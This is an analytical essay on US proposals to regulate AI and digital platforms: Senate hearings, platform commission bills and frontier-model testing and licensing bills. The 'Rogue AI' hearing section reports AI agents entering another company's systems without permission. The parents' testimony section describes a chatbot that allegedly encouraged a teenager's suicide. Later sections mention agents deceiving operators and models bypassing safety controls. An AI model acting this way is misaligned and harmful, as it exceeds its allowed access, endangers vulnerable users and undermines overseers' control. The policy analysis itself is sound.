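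The other witnesses were less united than Cruz later suggested when he said all four had called European-style rules disastrous. Su and Smith agreed with Altman, and Smith also warned against "preapproval requirements", including in the states, though he had supported licensing less than two years earlier. Intrator said only that a patchwork of regulations would cause friction. The Democrats had also changed their position. Schatz said he didn't think anyone on his side of the room was proposing European-style preapproval.

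### Why his answer changed

Altman told Schatz that he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". As an example, he said OpenAI often had to launch new features later in the European Union because of a long process before a model could be released, and that users there found the delays painful. This is a reasonable argument against slow approval, but it doesn't explain why he no longer proposed faster approval.

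Competition with China may also have influenced Altman. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, and several senators at the hearing worried about losing the lead. But in 2023, when he still wanted an agency, Altman had already cited losing ground to China as a risk of regulation. If competition with China changed his mind, he must have come to think the risk was much greater.

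Others saw business and political motives behind Altman's testimony. Fortune (2025) noted that the whole hearing was about winning the AI race, and that OpenAI had announced an international expansion of its $500 billion Stargate data center project the day before. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, in the newsletter thezvi, included a guess that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". OpenAI now needed permits, electricity and the goodwill of an administration that disliked AI regulation.

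A more cynical explanation is that Altman never wanted strict regulation. A licensing system might have protected OpenAI from competitors, and asking for one made the company look responsible. Time magazine reported in June 2023, a month after his testimony, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of their AI law. But Altman had asked the Senate to spare small companies and open-source developers, which doesn't fit well with trying to keep them out. A company can also want licensing for a few very powerful models and still oppose a broad European law.

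The business explanation has somewhat more support than Altman's own, because Smith shifted his position in the same direction over the same period, as the political mood in Washington changed. But two executives from closely linked companies could both have learned the same lesson from Europe. The hearing transcripts are not enough to show which explanation is right, though internal messages from 2023 might be.

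### The parents' testimony of September 2025

On September 16, 2025, Hawley led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime in a hearing on chatbots. Three parents testified, along with Robbie Torney of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine said the chatbot began as a homework helper, became a confidant and ended as a "suicide coach". By his count, it had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI in Florida over her son's death, also testified. A Texas mother, who appeared as Jane Doe, said her son had begun harming himself after using the same service. She said that when she sued, the company tried to force her into private arbitration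 and argued that its terms limited its liability to $100.

OpenAI later denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. A parent's account cannot establish how often chatbots do this or what would have happened without them. But the parents had read the conversations, so their evidence about what the chatbots wrote was much stronger than a survey's. They also described an ordinary product that millions of teenagers used, while most 2023 witnesses had asked for licenses or tests for unusually powerful or high-risk systems.

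Doe asked Congress to require safety testing and outside certification before AI products reached the public, and to protect families' right to sue. Hawley was most interested in the lawsuits. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages on the day of the hearing. The hearing may have influenced the announcement, but the company was already under pressure from the Raines' lawsuit and questions from the FTC.

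### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

Hawley held another hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), on September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord. It took place in a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management. The hearing focused mainly on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents entered, without permission, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Russell had told senators in 2023 that developers should have to withdraw a system that did this. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission.

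Hawley returned to his argument of May 2023, telling the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he planned a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His examples were an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Liability is suited to such cases because the victims know what happened to them and can usually prove their losses, neither of which is usually true when the harm is lost sleep.

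Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said the FTC's existing powers and state injury law could already support some cases. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which makes little sense for a software agent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing group Apollo Research, wanted evaluations to be compulsory while companies develop models and use them internally. He also wanted developers to keep agents' written reasoning so investigators could follow what the agents had done. The leaders of METR and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also testified.

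Altman did not attend. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, and OpenAI replied that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. The company also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. There is no public transcript of those meetings to compare with Altman's earlier testimony, though they may have been more useful than a hearing to the people writing bills.

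Most Republicans on the subcommittee did not side with Hawley. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to keep up with China, though Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and incident reports. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim of New Jersey said Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments. Blumenthal, who had called for a regulatory agency in July 2023, urged his colleagues to support a bill he and Hawley had written that would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing advanced AI.

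## Proposals for a commission over digital platforms

Think tanks and senators have produced detailed designs for a federal agency, including two bills that would each create a commission over digital platforms, the online services that connect users with one another or with sellers. Both commissions would supervise large feeds, but platforms would not need approval from either one before launching a new ranking formula.

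### What the think tanks thought the FTC could not do

In 2019 Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called for a Digital Platform Act to deal with competition and content moderation, according to Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023). Feld drew on communications law, which imposes permanent duties on telephone companies and broadcasters, whereas the FTC mostly acts after a company has done something wrong. He also proposed judging a platform's power by the "cost of exclusion", or how much a person or business loses without access to it.

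The same year, a committee convened by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center proposed a "Digital Authority". Its economists worried that when everyone wants to join the most popular service, one company can come to dominate the market before an antitrust case is over. The committee also wanted the FTC to have access to platforms' internal databases so that it could study the platforms' effects on society.

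In 2020, Harvard's Shorenstein Center published a proposal for a Digital Platform Agency that would promote competition and enforce a duty of care, an obligation to anticipate and reduce the harm a service may do. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote the proposal with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman. They doubted that an agency responsible for most of the economy could give platforms enough attention.

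The Brookings essay agrees with them and adds that the goals of privacy and competition can conflict. European privacy law lets people move their data from one company to another, but legislators had not settled what happens to other people's information in a user's emails and contact lists. Regulators decided that the new company could receive this information but could not use it to market to those people. A regulator trying to promote competition might allow the marketing, since a small rival needs to find customers. Brookings concludes that one agency should make both decisions.

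This is a good argument for regulating privacy and competition together, but the video app's new weight raises neither a privacy problem nor a competition problem. A specialist agency would help in that case mainly by employing people who can interpret an A/B test. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, argued that the FTC and the Justice Department lacked the expert staff for sustained oversight. His spokesperson told TechTarget that antitrust reform does not address algorithms that addict young people.

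### Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act

Bennet introduced his bill in 2022 and revised it in May 2023 with Peter Welch of Vermont. Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) explains that the new version explicitly covered algorithms that generate content or make decisions and required audits and public risk assessments from certain platforms. Axios (2023) reported that the revision also added rules on age verification and on product design for children.

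The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary between users, and between users and whoever offers them goods or services, including the platform itself. The definition excludes news organizations, small platform businesses and companies whose online sales are a trivial part of their business.

The video app clearly qualifies, because people use it to show each other videos and advertisers use it to reach them. A companion chatbot is a harder case because it offers users a service but doesn't connect them with one another, and the word "and" in the definition could mean that a platform has to do both. Bennet and Welch probably meant to include chatbots, since the definition mentions "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", but a chatbot company could dispute that reading in court.

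Stricter rules would apply to "systemically important" platforms. The commission would have to give a platform this label if it met four conditions:

- It is open to the public.
- It has significant engagement among its users, for example through groups or shared posts.
- It does business mainly across state or national borders.
- It has significant economic, social or political effects nationwide.

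The bill sets no minimum number of users. The commission would define nationwide effects by rule, and could consider daily users, market power, influence over the spread of news and the harm a person suffers when a platform excludes them. The last factor closely resembles Feld's cost of exclusion. Even a widely used chatbot could again go uncovered, because its users mostly don't engage with each other.

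The president would appoint five commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. They could not own shares in companies they significantly regulated. The bill does not limit the president's power to remove commissioners, so a president could fire them at will, and *Trump v. Slaughter* would not invalidate any of its provisions.

Congress could give the commission up to $100 million in its first year and up to $500 million a year from 2027. The larger amount is more than the FTC's whole 2026 budget. Congress would have to approve the money each year. The commission would favor applicants with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and would have a research office of at least 20 people. It could also train unpaid engineers and data scientists to look for violations.

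An 18-member Code Council would draft codes of conduct and technical standards. Six members would represent platforms, six would come from public interest groups and universities, and six would be technical experts. Once the commission started work on a code, the council would have between 180 and 360 days to vote on whether to recommend one. The commission would then take public comments for 45 to 90 days and adopt, change or reject the draft.

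Platforms would have a third of the council's seats and could form a majority if four technical experts voted with them. But they could not block a rule, because the commission could reject the council's advice or write rules without it. The commission would also avoid the trial-like steps that slow the FTC's rulemaking.

**Powers over algorithms.** The commission would have to decide, within 180 days of having three confirmed commissioners, whether to write certain rules for systemically important platforms. The rules could require recommendation systems to be "fair, transparent, and without harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias". They could also require audits, data for outside researchers, and regular public assessments of the spread of harmful content.

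The commission could decide against all of these rules, but within the same 180 days it would have to write a design code for products used by children. The code would have to list prohibited design features, which the bill does not specify. A commission could ban autoplay at night or require only a reminder to take a break, so the bill's effect on teenagers would depend heavily on who the president appointed.

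**Penalties.** In any year, a platform that knowingly broke the rules could owe up to 15% of its worldwide annual revenue, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. The commission could also order a company to stop a practice or compensate its victims. State attorneys general and people who said a platform had harmed them could sue in federal court.

The penalties for withholding information, such as the results of an A/B test, would be heavy enough to deter most companies. A systemically important platform that filed its annual report late, or did not answer a question within 30 days, would owe $10,000 a day for the first 30 days. After that, the commission could charge up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each further day. If the provision is read literally, 15 of those further days could cost a platform as much as the yearly maximum for breaking the commission's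 other rules.

### Warren and Graham's licensing bill

In July 2023, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, the Republican who had argued for licensing at the May hearing, introduced a 158-page bill covering competition, content moderation, privacy and national security. A summary from Graham's office describes the proposed Digital Consumer Protection Commission as an independent, bipartisan regulator for the biggest platforms, such as Facebook, Google and Amazon.

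The proposal's most unusual part is an Office of Licensing. Only operators of platforms designated as "dominant" would need a license, and the designation would depend on monthly active users and annual sales (Lenhart, 2023, *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*). Every year, the platform's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would jointly certify that it was following the rest of the law.

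The bill would also require a dominant platform to tell users when it removes their posts and let them appeal. The platform could not favor its own products over competitors' or force customers to buy one product to get another. Lenhart notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have to spin off their cloud businesses, because the bill would ban some conflicts of interest between running a platform and competing on it.

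The office could revoke a license if the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused harm and had not taken measures to address it. A company could therefore keep its license after breaking the law once, or several times in minor ways, or after serious misconduct that it had started to fix.

The Warren–Graham license would go to a company, much as a charter goes to a bank. Officials would not examine each new model or ranking formula. Sam Altman had requested a quite different license two months earlier, one for powerful AI models.

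The privacy part of the bill would apply much more widely, to companies of any size that handle personal data. It includes a duty of care, which forbids designing a service in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical, psychological or several other kinds of injury. A separate duty requires companies to reduce heightened risks from the material on a platform they own or from "engagement with" it. The phrase "engagement with" could cover sleep lost to watching a cooking video, even if the video itself is harmless.

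The U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) also covers software that changes every week, because it defines an algorithm to include the process "as it evolves over time, not just at its original point of creation". The company behind the video app could not claim that the law applied only to the formula in use when the commission first examined the app.

### The video app under both bills

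Suppose Congress had passed one of these bills a few years ago, and the video app is large enough to fall under the bill's strictest rules. The company gives watch time more weight, and teenagers start going to bed later.

Under Bennet's bill, the company has broken the children's design code if the code requires platforms to measure how ranking changes affect minors' use after midnight, because it launched without that check. The commission doesn't have to prove that anyone lost sleep. With worldwide revenue of $10 billion, the company could owe up to $1.5 billion if it acted knowingly.

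If the code doesn't mention ranking, the new weight is probably legal. Parents could complain to the commission, which would have to finish any investigation within 180 days, but the company would have broken no rule. The commission could still demand the A/B test results, see the rise in late-night viewing and write a rule. That might take about a year, far less than many FTC rules have taken, but the company would owe nothing for the months before the rule.

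Under the Warren–Graham bill, the duty of care would already apply, so the commission would not need to foresee the problem. Its lawyers would have to show that the new weight caused injury or was likely to. They would face much the same gap in the evidence as the FTC, but would have the advantage that the duty explicitly covers psychological injury.

The license would matter less than it sounds, because a single change to a weight is neither repeated nor egregious, and the company could restore the old weight as soon as officials objected. The annual certification might do more good, because a chief information officer who has to sign a statement about the duty of care has a reason to ask the engineers, before launch, whether anyone checked how the change would affect teenagers.

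| | Bennet and Welch | Warren and Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before the change | No | No, because the license covers the company |
| Whether the change is illegal at first | Only if a rule already covers it | Possibly, under the duty of care |
| What officials must prove | That the company broke the rule | That the change caused or was likely to cause injury |
| Most severe penalty | Up to 15% of yearly worldwide revenue | Loss of the license, though not for one such change |
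| A small competitor using the same weight | Probably exempt | No license, but the same duty of care |

Bennet's commission would be better at finding out what happened and preventing it from happening again. The Warren–Graham commission could act against the original change, but might well lose the case. A commission that could both write specific rules, as Bennet's could, and enforce a general duty of care would do better than either.

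Revoking a license is also politically difficult. Closing an app with 100 million users would anger most of them, and the company would know that officials were reluctant to do it, as Trump was with TikTok. John Wihbey, a media scholar who attended the 2026 summit on a new regulator, suggests a less severe penalty in his book *Governing Babel*: limiting the growth of irresponsible platforms, such as by banning them from adding users or advertisers, according to a bibliography from the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics (2026). Under such a ban, the video app's current users would keep their feed while the company ran the missing test.

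### Two narrower designs

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a Data Protection Agency in 2020 and expanded the proposal in 2021. A single director would run the agency, which would write and enforce privacy rules and supervise large companies that collect personal data. The 2021 version would also let the agency regulate "high-risk" uses of data, including some automated decisions.

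A privacy agency might have jurisdiction over a video app's ranking, because the ranking depends on data about what each person watches. But privacy rules mostly govern what data a company collects and whether people agreed to it. A company could comply fully and still run a feed that keeps a teenager awake. The advantage of a privacy agency is that it would avoid most disputes over online speech.

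The Algorithmic Accountability Act would direct the FTC, rather than a new agency, to require impact assessments from large companies that use or sell automated systems for important decisions. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that has supported the bill since its first version in 2019, says these include decisions about education, employment, health care and housing. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) also covers "augmented critical decision processes", in which people make the decision with a program's help, so a bank could not avoid an assessment by having an employee approve whatever its software recommended.

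The 2022 version would also have given the FTC a Bureau of Technology and 75 more staff to enforce the law. The bureau's engineers could also have worked on the FTC's other cases, including those about feeds. The assessments would not have covered feeds, because choosing the next video is not a decision about someone's job or home.

The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, a 2022 House bill, came closer to creating a regulator for feeds. It would have put a bureau for overseeing online services inside the FTC, Tech Policy Press reported. The bureau could have started with the FTC's existing lawyers and offices, but it might have had to compete with the agency's other work for funding.

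All the bills for a new agency have expired, because a bill dies when the two-year Congress in which members introduced it ends.

| Bill | Who would enforce it | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act | New five-member commission | May 2023 | Expired in January 2025 |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act | New commission with a licensing office | July 2023 | Expired in January 2025 |
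| Data Protection Act | New agency with one director | June 2021 | Expired in January 2023 |
| Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act | New bureau in the FTC | 2022 | Expired in January 2023 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | FTC | June 2025 in the Senate, September 2025 in the House | In committee; expires in January 2027 |

The Warren–Graham bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no later action. The bill had one Republican sponsor but advanced no further than the bills that had none. The Algorithmic Accountability Act has only Democratic sponsors in both chambers, including 31 in the House, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

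### Whether "platform" covers too much

Critics often object that a platform commission would regulate a large part of the economy. The Warren–Graham definition includes any website or app where users can post content for others, buy things from independent sellers or search a large volume of information. It also covers operating systems, advertising exchanges and digital assistants. These businesses have different customers and cause different problems, so an official who understands video recommendations may know little about how an app store treats software developers.

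Both bills partly address this by reserving their toughest rules for the largest companies. Bennet's commission could also exempt classes of platforms and would have to tailor its rules to platforms' size and other features. These provisions would protect a small site such as a knitting forum, but the commission would still have a long list of possible subjects. Its goals under Bennet's bill include promoting competition, civic engagement, public safety, a diversity of views and fair algorithms. With five commissioners and limited staff, it would have to postpone work on some of these, and companies and politicians would lobby over which ones.

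The privacy part of the Warren–Graham bill extends well beyond digital platforms. Its definition of a "covered entity" includes banks, airlines and companies subject to a 1921 law on meatpackers, if they handle personal data. It is not obvious that a commission responsible for supervising feeds and deciding whether to break up Amazon should also make airlines protect their passengers' records, though there are good reasons to require that protection.

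A size threshold also selects companies by how large they are rather than how much harm they could do. Lenhart notes that many supporters of licensing would rather define high-risk uses, such as hiring or facial recognition, and require approval for those. A companion chatbot with 200,000 teenage users would probably not need a license under the Warren–Graham bill, although it could harm each of them more than a shopping site harms its customers. However, a new company may be unable to afford the approval process for high-risk uses.

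Lenhart had not decided whether she supported licensing. She has health problems and was grateful that drugs and medical devices need approval, but she thought platforms covered so many subjects that judging their risks would take experts from across the government. This difficulty is a reason to give a new agency a narrower job. Congress could leave competition to the FTC and the Justice Department and limit the commission to programs that rank content or converse with users, including chatbots that don't connect users to each other. Bennet's definition of an "algorithmic process" already covers most of these programs and would be a better basis for the agency's jurisdiction than his definition of a platform.

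A narrow agency would again leave privacy and competition decisions to different officials, creating the conflict between goals that Brookings describes. Brookings would accept a gradual approach, in which Congress could pass new standards, have the FTC administer them, and create a separate agency years later. Similarly, the FTC administered the first federal securities law until Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934.

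### The questions left open in February 2026

Many of the people behind these designs met at George Washington University on February 25, 2026, for a summit on a "new digital regulator". Participants included Feld, Kimmelman, Wihbey and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress. The organizers had collected more than 20 papers, books, bills and other works that proposed or analyzed such an agency. In March they published *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), a list of unanswered questions.

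Some of the organizers' questions were about whether a commission or a single director would run the agency better, how to protect its work when a new president takes office, and how to keep the industry from capturing it. The June ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* partly answered these questions by making commissioners as easy to fire as most directors, though a commission's members can still disagree in public.

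The organizers also asked which industries the agency should cover and how it should divide the work with the FTC, the FCC, NIST and state regulators. Bennet's bill deals with overlap mainly by telling agencies to consult one another and sign agreements. That may work when they want the same thing, but it doesn't settle who decides disputes.

How to fund the agency was also an open question. Lenhart and Ramzanali list industry fees, like those that pay for much of the FDA's work, and transfers from the Federal Reserve, like those that fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Either could protect the agency if Congress tried to cut off its funding. But fees would make its budget depend on the companies it regulated, which could worsen regulatory capture.

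The organizers asked how the available enforcement tools compare in speed, cost and effectiveness, and whether the agency should handle licenses or corporate charters. They also asked how it could support testing before release, through licensing, trials or "sandboxes", in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. Several other questions were about journalism, including whether anyone can reliably score the quality of news and what the agency could do about it under the First Amendment.

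The list has no question about how to measure a feed's effects on its users. For the video app, that question may matter more than the choice between a commission and a director, because either would need to know how much sleep teenagers were losing and whether the new weight was the cause.

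## Proposals to test or license AI models before release

Neither platform commission would examine a new AI model before its release. Between 2014 and 2017, legal scholars published the first designs for an agency that might do so. Members of Congress released most of the current proposals in the second half of 2026, when AI agents had begun hacking into other companies' systems. Nearly all of these proposals would give the work to an existing department, usually Commerce, and apply only to the most powerful models.

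### Three academic designs

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the mildest proposal in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). His commission would advise other agencies and, at least at first, write no rules. One of his examples was the investigation of Toyota cars that seemed to accelerate by themselves, in which transportation officials needed NASA's engineers to find out whether the software was at fault. Calo wanted a permanent group of experts to help with driverless cars, drones, surgical robots and trading programs. Frances Haugen later made much the same argument about social media.

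In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. A company would test its system and send the agency the results. If the agency certified the system, an injured person could win damages only by showing negligence. If a company sold an uncertified system, it would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had been careful.

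A company that trusts its product could therefore skip the agency and accept the risk. This approach works best when victims know what injured them. Parents suing over the video app's new weight would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the weight caused their child to lose sleep.

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) goes furthest. It suggests that an agency could sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them:

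- **White box:** follows a fixed set of instructions.
- **Gray box:** involves some chance, but people can easily predict and explain what it does.
- **Black box:** behaves in ways that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain.
- **Sentient:** can pass for a human in conversation.
- **Singularity:** can repeatedly improve itself.

The agency could set standards for performance and design, or require companies to disclose how an algorithm works. It could also keep a complex and dangerous algorithm off the market until the company showed that it was safe and effective for its intended use and that the company had guarded against misuse.

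Tutt's scale would probably class the video app's recommender as a black box, because it predicts with a trained model. The new weight would need approval only if officials also thought the feed was dangerous. Even then, the company could argue that the intended use of a feed is to show people videos they will watch, and that the new weight made it better at this. A test based on intended use, like the FDA's definition of a drug, would therefore protect a company that harmed people by accident.

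### Hawley and Blumenthal's two plans

In September 2023, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline that called for an independent body to license AI developers. Developers would need a license to build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, they would have to test models before release, manage the models' risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The outline also called for a right to sue, a statement that Section 230 does not protect AI, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

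Two years later the senators introduced a much narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. The program would assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, these include loss of control, a foreign adversary's use of a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market.

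Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and supply the information officials asked for. A developer that refused could not release its system, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it released it anyway. A developer that cooperated could release its system even if it did badly in the tests. The department would study the results and recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

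In September 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders to bring this bill, S. 2938, to a vote. In their letter, quoted by Solender, they argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, preferred light regulation, which may be why the senators appealed to the leaders.

Hawley still pursued other parts of the 2023 outline. He supported Richard Durbin's bill to make AI companies liable under product safety law, and a third bill on children's use of chatbots. Separate bills can attract different supporters, but passing the testing bill would not create the licensing body proposed in the 2023 outline.

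### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require large developers to publish safety plans. They would also have to report safety incidents to federal and state officials and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The draft would protect whistleblowers and let the commerce secretary set minimum quality standards, but developers would not need approval to release a model.

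The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) said many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies as H.R. 9925. In the text that Trahan's office published, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they grow:

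- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it at release, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A developer must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
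- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an assessor licensed by the government.

The auditor checks whether a company has kept the promises in its framework, while the assessor judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill defines a catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does.

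This test could be very permissive. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model would easily pass if it brought its users $1 billion in benefits. An assessor could decide to give disasters extra weight, but the bill doesn't require this. Nobody can reliably estimate such probabilities, so competent assessors could disagree about the same model.

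An assessor would have advantages that METR lacked at Anthropic. The company would have to show it unredacted records and let it talk to staff. The assessor would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would cover models the company used only internally. Officials could revoke the assessor's license if it lost its independence or if models it approved turned out to be too risky.

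But the company would choose the assessor, and so few developers are large enough to need one that an assessor could lose much of its business by offending a single client. The bill tries to limit this risk with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government study of the assessor market. It also protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which would encourage organizations to become assessors but remove one incentive to be thorough.

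After a critical report, a company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge the answer. The bill sets no specific penalty for a company that rejects the assessor's advice, though officials could require some corrections by rule.

### How the government could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". For example, if an assessor concluded that a new model would break into hospital systems on its own, the assessor would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, who could then issue a provisional order suspending the model. The secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem and respond before issuing the order, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait.

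The developer has until March 15 to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by April 14. The provisional order ends on April 19 unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Disobeying either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

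Before a final order, courts could hear a constitutional challenge but not review the evidence. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse on April 19, no court would ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for longer than Anthropic did in June 2026 before a judge examined the reasons.

The developer would still have better protection than Anthropic had, including written reasons and a deadline. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use an export control letter for that purpose. They might try to get around this rule by citing another reason, such as a foreign army's access to the technology, and a court would then have to decide what their real reason was.

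The July version would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Unlike the ban in the June draft, this one had no expiration date. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the government to see AI models before release. His first bill, from July 2026, would require developers to register each frontier model and give the National Security Agency (NSA) its weights and runtime details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that did not comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

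The bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, covering any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This would include small but dangerous models that a threshold for computing power would miss. But developers would find it harder to know whether the law applied to them, since they might have to test a model to find out. Giving the NSA a copy of the weights would also create another place from which someone could steal them.

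In September Warner pressed for a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and give the government access to advanced models 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in urgent cases. The July bill's incident reporting system was voluntary, according to a release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

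The 45-day period would be longer than the voluntary 30-day period in President Trump's June order. If a developer had a model ready on March 1 and gave officials access that day, it could release the model to the public on April 15 at the earliest. Testers would have more time to find problems, but the delay could matter to a company whose rival was about to release a similar model.

Senator Warner had planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 24 (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026). He asked on September 29, and Cruz blocked the request. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

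Cruz's public statements around that time suggest two reasons for the objection. He wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), whereas Warner's bill gave a central role to a government board. Cruz also wanted a federal standard to address what he called the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He was negotiating his own bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, and passing Warner's would have reduced his bargaining power.

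### The proposals of late 2026

Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee again in January, published a six-point framework on October 7. Under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, with stricter review for systems that have dangerous abilities or might improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that government experts might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might examine whether agents could deceive their operators.

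This division makes sense, because weapons tests can require classified information and tests for deception usually don't. But the framework leaves enforcement to later negotiations, so it does not settle what would happen to a model that failed. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had supported a bill under which NIST's testing standards would be voluntary.

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she said they were still talking. The new version would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and would no longer override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two other proposals and finds it the least prescriptive, because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

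Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a full draft about two weeks later. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs' office, Maloy said developers should show that "they've done their homework" before wide use. She also welcomed that the bill leaves room for Utah's own safeguards.

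The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The evaluators would resemble bank examiners much more than METR does, because a company could not ask them to leave.

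CAISI, the testing unit at NIST, could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because officials would first have to measure that rate. METR's results for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company could be within the limit by one method and far over it by another.

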